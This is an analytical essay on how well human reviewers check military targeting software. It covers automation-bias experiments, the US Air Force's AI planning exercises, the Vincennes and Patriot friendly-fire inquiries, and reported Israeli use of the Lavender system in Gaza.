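Suppose a list contains *T* true flags and *F* false ones, and a reviewer rejects a share *r* of the true flags and a share *c* of the false ones. The approved list then holds *T*(1 − *r*) true flags and *F*(1 − *c*) false ones, so

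precision afterwards = *T*(1 − *r*) / (*T*(1 − *r*) + *F*(1 − *c*)).

The review multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*), so precision rises only if *c* is larger than *r*. If the two are equal, precision does not change, whether the reviewer approves everything or tosses a coin for each name. Tossing a coin would halve the number of wrongful attacks, but only by halving all attacks, and a person on the approved list would be as likely to be a civilian as before.

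The imaginary town's list had 1,800 true flags and 4,900 false ones. The table is for a hypothetical reviewer who wrongly rejects a tenth of the true flags.

| False flags rejected (*c*) | True flags approved | False flags approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,620 | 4,410 | 27% |
| 50% | 1,620 | 2,450 | 40% |
| 80% | 1,620 | 980 | 62% |
| 95% | 1,620 | 245 | 87% |

Even if a reviewer caught half of the machine's mistakes, 60 per cent of the targets that reviewer approved would still be mistakes. The army could meanwhile truthfully report that its staff reject 39 per cent of what the machine proposes. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of a good check. The quality of the check depends on the gap between *c* and *r*, and nobody can calculate either without knowing which flags were false.

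### Advice from a robot that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which people had almost nothing to check the machine against. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did this twelve times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and never learned which answers were right.

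In the first experiment, 135 people recruited through a university met a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. They reversed in 67.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A humanlike manner made little difference, since people still reversed in 65.1 per cent of cases when the machine only displayed its verdict in a text box.

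These figures give a rough estimate of *c* and *r*. Suppose the people in the first experiment were equally good at recognising enemies and civilians. Going by their first answers, they would reject 72 per cent of false flags and 28 per cent of true ones, raising precision in the town from 27 to 49 per cent. After hearing the robot, they would reject about a third of the false flags and a tenth of the true ones, raising precision to only about 33 per cent.

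It is less clear that the participants were foolish. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9, and they received no feedback that could have corrected them. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed that the robot disagreed half the time and concluded that it was faulty, but few people would be able to tell from this that it was guessing. A robot that guessed would disagree with a typical participant in about six trials out of twelve, and one that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree in about four. The robot did describe itself as fallible, but it did not say how often it failed.

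The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. Its designers also state that the task does not model real military procedure. But the experiment shows fairly clearly what happens when a reviewer has neither independent evidence nor a known error rate, and lacking both makes the reviewer's approval a doubtful form of control.

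### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

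An adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants received none in some rounds.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. The 16 per cent figure is based on few people, however. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the background index, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

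How often people change their answers is also an ambiguous measure, because it counts both useful corrections and mistakes. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. When they changed their answers on an algorithm's advice, about 50 per cent of the changes were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with a lot.

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had also been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to determine the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the fitted model estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching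 to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background.

The cadets' greater resistance to bad advice is a real difference, but a good reviewer also has to recognise the aircraft. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, which is a generous assumption given the time limit, cadets would end up rejecting about 69 per cent of the AI's wrong identifications and the public about 34 per cent. About 25 points of that 35-point gap come from recognising the aircraft, and only 10 from resisting bad advice.

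Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates that aversion. They counted about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, and random advice would have contradicted people in only about half of those rounds. In many of the apparent rejections, the person therefore probably already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

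Cadets hardly distinguished between human and AI advisers, but they changed their answer almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim they could not check, and an inflated accuracy figure would mislead a careful officer in the same way.

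### Military personnel deciding whether to strike

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite of automation bias. It used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study included two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), an Israeli legal scholar who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap.

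This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not simply defer to a machine, and it comes from people much closer to the job than students are. But the reported result concerns willingness to approve, and a general reluctance to trust software could raise *r* as much as *c*. If reviewers rejected an extra fifth of the machine's proposals, right and wrong alike, fewer people would die, but the approved list would be as inaccurate as before. To find out whether the reluctance improves the list, researchers would have to plant false targets and see whether participants reject those more often than real ones.

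The setting may also have made participants more careful. One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether they behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, and pointed to reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations. He worries more about the number of targets software can produce. In his example, a human process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while software might produce fifty a day.

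In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops. The stranger might carry a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had no labels, and others had labels like those of object-recognition software, some correct and some incorrect. Participants moved a crosshair and clicked to shoot.

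The labels made no statistically significant difference. The cadets were not noticeably misled by wrong labels or helped by right ones, although they made enough errors that right labels could have helped. In one series of clips, they made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues also note that they had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

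Holbrook's participants followed the robot's advice even though it had given a similar warning. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Australian cadets could still see the person on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The people and the form of the advice also differed, among other things, so the comparison is suggestive at most. This explanation fits the aircraft experiments, in which people who had done well in practice changed their answers less often.

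### The Air Force's planning exercises

The US Air Force has tested software at a later stage of targeting. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) exercises, people and programs produce "courses of action", or plans for using particular aircraft and weapons against given targets or for solving related problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Nobody has to identify the targets, but an officer who receives the machine's plans has to find the bad ones.

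The Air Force held three exercises in 2025. It said the first made planning seven times faster without extra mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second, staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the machine's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier.

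On those figures the software was 400 times as fast, not counting any time spent checking its plans. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the ten plans, the job takes about ten minutes and the software is only about five times as fast. A mistake about sensors and weather might well take more than a minute to find, and only someone who knows the sensors could find it. Most of the promised speed therefore depends on the Air Force accepting very little checking.

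The third exercise produced the most impressive results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" and that the tool took under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the exercises, said his staff saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up).

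Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force did the scoring itself. Henley lists the units that organised the event but does not say who scored the plans or what made a plan valid. One of the seven competing teams came from the Shadow Operations Center, the Air Force unit that hosted the exercise and helped to run it. Outsiders have no way to recalculate the scores, which may still be correct.

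The comparison also favours the machines in ways that Ohlund partly acknowledged to Breaking Defense. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The makers of the winning tool had reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that their software could process them. The 97 per cent score is for the best tool only, while the 48 per cent figure is for the human plans generally. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

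The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The exercise with the 97 per cent score was therefore a weak test of the kind of error that Claude had described after the previous exercise. The published results of both exercises omit the share of bad machine plans that officers caught, which is needed to judge Claude's assurance that a human will stay in the loop to make sure the plans are viable.

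### What might help reviewers catch more

Much of this research tested volunteers rather than trained crews, so its results may not fully apply to crews. The most alarming figures come from students and online participants doing a memory task, and the three studies with military samples all found less deference to machines. Training may be part of the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. Their cadets volunteered, were all at one American academy, and took the test three years after the public did.

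The objection does not settle much about real operations, though. Cadets are not experienced crews either, and the Israeli participants, whatever their experience, were answering a survey rather than working a night shift. Trained air-defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Operators also face hundreds of flags over many weeks, whereas these experiments used about a dozen decisions. Long exposure to a good machine could make their checking worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the formula, a better machine reduces *F* but may also reduce *c*, which would cancel part of the improvement.

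The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Israeli study, more detail made people as willing to act on the software's information as on an officer's and, according to the abstract, promoted more thoughtful evaluation. This greater willingness to act would be good if people mainly stopped rejecting true flags, but bad if they also began to accept false ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation drawn from the machine's own data is not independent evidence, and it can fit the object even when the identification is wrong. For example, "long chassis, tilted frame" describes both a launcher and a lorry carrying pipes.

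Displaying uncertainty can change behaviour, as the cadets' response to "still undergoing testing" shows. It raises *c* more than *r* only if the stated uncertainty tends to be higher where the machine is wrong. A calibrated score beside each flag would do this, but a general warning gives the operator no reason to doubt one flag more than another.

There is little direct evidence about how the time available affects people's checks. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and the hidden features. Holbrook's participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked and still deferred to the machine in most cases. Extra time probably helps much more when an operator can use it to call up another sensor or telephone someone near the site than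 when the operator can only keep looking at the same image.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and they still relied on it too much. A stronger rule would give that first answer some weight, for example by sending every disagreement between the reviewer and the machine to a second reviewer who has seen neither answer. The first reviewer would also need to see some unflagged cases, because anyone who knows that the machine flagged everything in the queue already knows its advice.

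An army could also measure its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary queue. About 400 known false flags, added over some weeks, would be enough to estimate *c* to within about five percentage points, and a similar number of known true flags would do the same for *r*. The false flags would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who rejects every school bus may still approve a lorry carrying pipes.

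## Air-defence crews who misjudged aircraft: Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Researchers can plant false targets in an experiment and count how many participants catch them, but the participants know that nobody will shoot at them. Accident inquiries cover only a few cases, but they examine real crews under threat, sometimes with a recording of the machine's data. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

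### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and displays them on consoles and large screens. On the morning of 3 July, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz after some of them had shot at its helicopter. The crew also had reason to expect a threat from the air. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines, and intelligence staff had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

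Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | Distance | Altitude in the ship's data | What the crew did |
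|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional task force it will fire at 20 miles |
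| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire; an operator, by his own later account, announces a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Others hear repeated reports of falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |

The missile struck the airliner at 13,500 feet. The airliner had climbed steadily, stayed in its airway and transmitted the code assigned by the control tower, and the Aegis system on the Vincennes had recorded all of this correctly. The ship's radio warnings gave the altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Yet the crew's report later that day described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The tapes show that at launch the aircraft was more than 5,000 feet higher and about 60 knots slower than the crew reported.

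### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The false identity came from IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III to reply. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for it. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

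Fogarty's team found a likely source for the Mode II code. The supervisor's IFF unit picked up replies from a chosen distance, and he had to move this window by hand. He had placed it over the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew out of the window but remained selected on his console, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground would have seemed to come from it. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer, which ties each reply to a particular track, never attached a Mode II code to Flight 655.

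The investigators could not fully explain the reports that the aircraft's altitude was falling. Most came from the tactical information coordinator, whose console showed it rising. He may have called out the distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he already believes. After the F-14 report, the same operator had queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply.

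The large screens could not show live altitudes, so anyone who wanted to check him had to read a number on a console. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, was watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. He left the air picture to an experienced officer sitting beside him, who had the correct altitude on his console but did not look at it. That officer testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He relied on his colleagues rather than a display that was right, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

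Some people doubted the label. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two men thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship. Rogers did not mention their view among his reasons for firing. The admiral who approved the engagement had no usable live data from the Vincennes, so he could not check the identification.

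Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the computer's data alone, and General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that this one kept closing without answering any warning. Crowe was right that Aegis could not prove the aircraft was an airliner, because the system was not designed to identify aircraft types. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar emissions. A correct report of a steady climb would have given him another reason to wait, although he had less than a minute left.

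Crowe had also given the public the first account of the incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described a plane outside its usual air corridor, diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The tapes proved this account wrong. Without them, investigators would have had to choose between the sworn recollections of the Vincennes's crew and those of the Sides's crew.

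Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF window follow the selected aircraft, and exercises that mixed airliners with attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Secretary of Defense announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. He also ordered the withdrawal of the only censure, a letter from Crist to the officer who had not looked at his console.

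### One minute to judge a Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In Iraq it was used to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Its software compares each track's flight path and other features with stored criteria, assigns the track to a class and displays the matching symbol on the operator's screen. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must authorise an attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it.

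Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet. A nearby Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply, and the crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules.

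The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had four possible checks, none of which worked or was available to them in time:

- **The encrypted IFF query.** The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The classification software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile, so silence told the crew little that was new.
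- **An unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used.** The battery had not loaded the codes. A unit without power might not have replied to this query either.
- **The wider air picture.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.
- **Waiting.** The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system.

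The inquiry also criticised the criteria as too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so an aircraft descending to land could match them. The investigators thought criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower. Someone could have corrected this months earlier, but the crew could not do so at their console.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

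In the next case, an American F-16 fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which then bombed a radar. The published summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, describes the incident in one sentence, saying that the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The board's full report is classified, so the public record does not show what the pilot could have checked.

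By April, commanders were keeping Patriot launchers on standby to try to give crews a second look at each target. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. In his account, radar interference created a track that the software classified as a ballistic missile, though no missile existed. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

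The Defense Science Board's summary instead implies that the software classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. On either account, the safeguard depended on the officer knowing which mode the system was in, and he either did not know or forgot. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

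### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles in 2003 a substantial success, whereas its success in the 1991 Gulf War had been much disputed. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, hitting eight and probably the ninth. The board blamed the accidents on three failings: an encrypted IFF system that had already performed badly in many exercises, poor links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war.

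Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the month-long campaign, and Patriot wrongly shot down two of them, or one for every 20,500 sorties. It engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven engagements were mistakes, a precision of 82 per cent. With so few real targets, 99 per cent precision would have required no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties. Two accidents are too few to give a stable rate, and many sorties never came near a battery, but friendly sorties so outnumbered enemy missiles that a crew trusting every symbol was bound to be wrong sooner or later.

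Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 working paper. Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its logic from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. Patriot worked lower down, among mixed air traffic, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence its decisions. Hawley writes that the Army nonetheless cut both the training and the experience of its crews after the 1991 war. He has an obvious interest in an account that proves him right, but the Army's own board also criticised the "rote drills" in crews' training and the blind faith that Patriot's developers and users placed in technology.

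Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated the Patriot incidents in 2004, and he summarised its findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left people to supervise what remained, and crews had then relied too much on the automation. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The formal requirement for "positive human control" had made little difference, because officials considered it met if someone was sitting at the console.

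### How far the changes went

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent without putting the launchers on standby. Instructors began using cases like those of 2003 and teaching trainees how to question the software's classifications.

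These changes gave operators more power to stop an attack, but their ability to judge when to do so improved less. Hawley's team tested a course in which crews repeatedly practised difficult cases, and the results were good. He reports in Armed Forces Journal that units then bought training equipment but mostly did not adopt the method. The Army also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became expert. In 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer than before and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

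*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to how the military buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and operators don't try it until changes have become expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway. The procurement explanation fits the IFF window that had to be moved by hand on the Vincennes and Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode. It does not explain the Tornado's broken IFF or the communications equipment that had not arrived.

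### When to believe the machine

On the Vincennes, the computer's data were correct, but people misread or ignored them. In the Tornado case, the software misclassified the aircraft and the crew had no independent evidence to contradict it. The obvious lesson of each accident would have made the other more likely. Telling crews to believe the computer might have saved Flight 655, but the Army had taught roughly that to the crew that shot down the Tornado. Telling crews to rely on experienced colleagues would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the air-defence officer did so.

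It helps to separate measurements from classifications. Aegis measured Flight 655's altitude by radar, and the airliner's own transponder reported nearly the same figure, so an officer had good grounds to believe it. "F-14" was an inference that a person made from one stray reply. "Anti-radiation missile" was also an inference, made by Patriot's software from broad criteria, but the screen showed it with a symbol, as if it were a fact. An operator who can see the height and speed behind a label can test the label, provided he knows how an airliner or a returning Tornado normally flies. If the track in the F/A-18 case was itself false, as Hawley believes, that test would not have been enough, and only another sensor or another unit could have shown that nothing was there.

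### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such accidents belong to a longer trend. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four, including Aegis and Patriot. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, with little to do until an emergency required them to make a very difficult judgement very quickly. After accidents, armed forces adjusted their tactics but seldom asked whether the division of labour between operators and machines was acceptable. Decades of this practice have established an unspoken norm that having a person at the console is enough control. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts fear that the norm will undercut any new law requiring meaningful human control.

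Bode and Watts would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's decision as well as abort it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could withhold fire but met none of the other requirements. The Vincennes supports their argument less well, because its crew had a large role and performed it badly. It is also hard to establish an unspoken norm from accidents, because they show that control failed but not that governments consider the failure acceptable. The Air Force's decision to withdraw Patriot's firing authority is evidence that governments sometimes do not. The history of "positive human control" is stronger evidence for Bode and Watts. By Hawley's account, this formal duty lasted about two decades but hardly affected how the Army designed or used its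 systems.

The military replies that missiles leave no time for more human control. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts much of this argument. The steps of intercepting a ballistic missile are too fast and complex for a person to direct, and in a mass attack an operator who insisted on approving each shot could let missiles through. Mistakes could also make up a smaller share of engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had hit them all and made the same two mistakes, 99.8 per cent of its engagements would have been correct. A heavy attack might well cause more mistakes, through interference or confusion, but insisting on a human check of each shot would still lead to far more deaths than it did in 2003.

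The reply is much weaker for the war the crews actually fought, in which a ballistic missile threatened a defended area about once every three days. Commanders could have kept automatic mode for mass attacks and required consent the rest of the time, roughly as Weapon Safe later allowed. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had only a minute to decide, but there had been time before the invasion to check the classification criteria. Testers could have run Patriot's software on recorded flights of friendly aircraft descending to land and counted how many it marked as anti-radiation missiles.

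## Lavender in Gaza: a claimed accuracy of 90 per cent

Israeli intelligence staff reportedly ran a check of this general kind in October 2023. They took a sample of the people in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants, investigated each one, and concluded that the program had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. Officers who used Lavender say the army then let them act on its output with almost no further review. The army rejects this account and denies that it uses any program to predict who is a terrorist.

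### What the officers described

Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and searched for other people who shared them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such characteristics for a similar machine, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

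Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabelled learning", which a Unit 8200 data scientist described in a lecture in February 2023. Trainers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group consists mostly of civilians but includes unidentified militants. When someone in this group gets a high score, the training data cannot show whether the program has found a militant or a civilian whose phone use resembles a militant's, so a person has to investigate.

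Before the war, the army bombed private homes only to kill senior commanders, a few dozen people whom officers could investigate individually. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target entered his family's home, where the air force could bomb him. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

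The Gospel, another Israeli program, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Its output reportedly includes tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. An accuracy figure for Lavender would not apply to the Gospel, because checking the Gospel's output means asking whether a building is a military objective, not whether a person belongs to an armed group. If the press accounts of power targets are right, an attack on such a building could be unlawful even if the Gospel described the building perfectly.

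The officers agree more about the method than about the dates. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the permissive rules on civilian deaths lasted for most of his service. These differences make it hard to estimate how many people the army attacked based only on Lavender's lists.

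### The military's answer

In their published response to the Guardian, which had reported the same testimony, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on the military operatives of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". They said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

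In their response, the IDF also reject the claims about civilian deaths. They say that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, on the information they have beforehand, and do not attack if it would be excessive. They also say that most munitions are precision-guided and that aircraft computers calculate the release point for the others. The IDF accuse Hamas of using civilians as human shields, say that their policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war, and reject "outright" the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A few days after the story appeared, UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, had defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

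Much of the IDF's response is compatible with what the officers said, because it describes what directives require, whereas they described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent and places the dispute at the stage after the system's initial output, when an analyst should vet the result. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long analysts spent examining proposed targets and how many they rejected, but its response contains neither figure.

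The army's denial that any program makes predictions is harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, the Unit 8200 officer described a tool for finding new terrorists, first used in Gaza in 2021, and said his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold". He also insisted that people make the final decisions. Ranking people by their resemblance to known militants is a form of prediction, though the army may mean only that no program makes the final decision.

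Later reporting has done more to support the officers' description of the software than to test their figures. The NZ Herald reported that Lavender uses a percentage score to predict whether a Palestinian belongs to a militant group. It also described a procedure closer to the army's account, in which an analyst vets software recommendations before a senior officer adds them to a target bank. According to Common Dreams, the army confirmed in 2025 that its intelligence directorate keeps a database that journalists had used to estimate civilian deaths, but called the published figures incorrect without explaining why.

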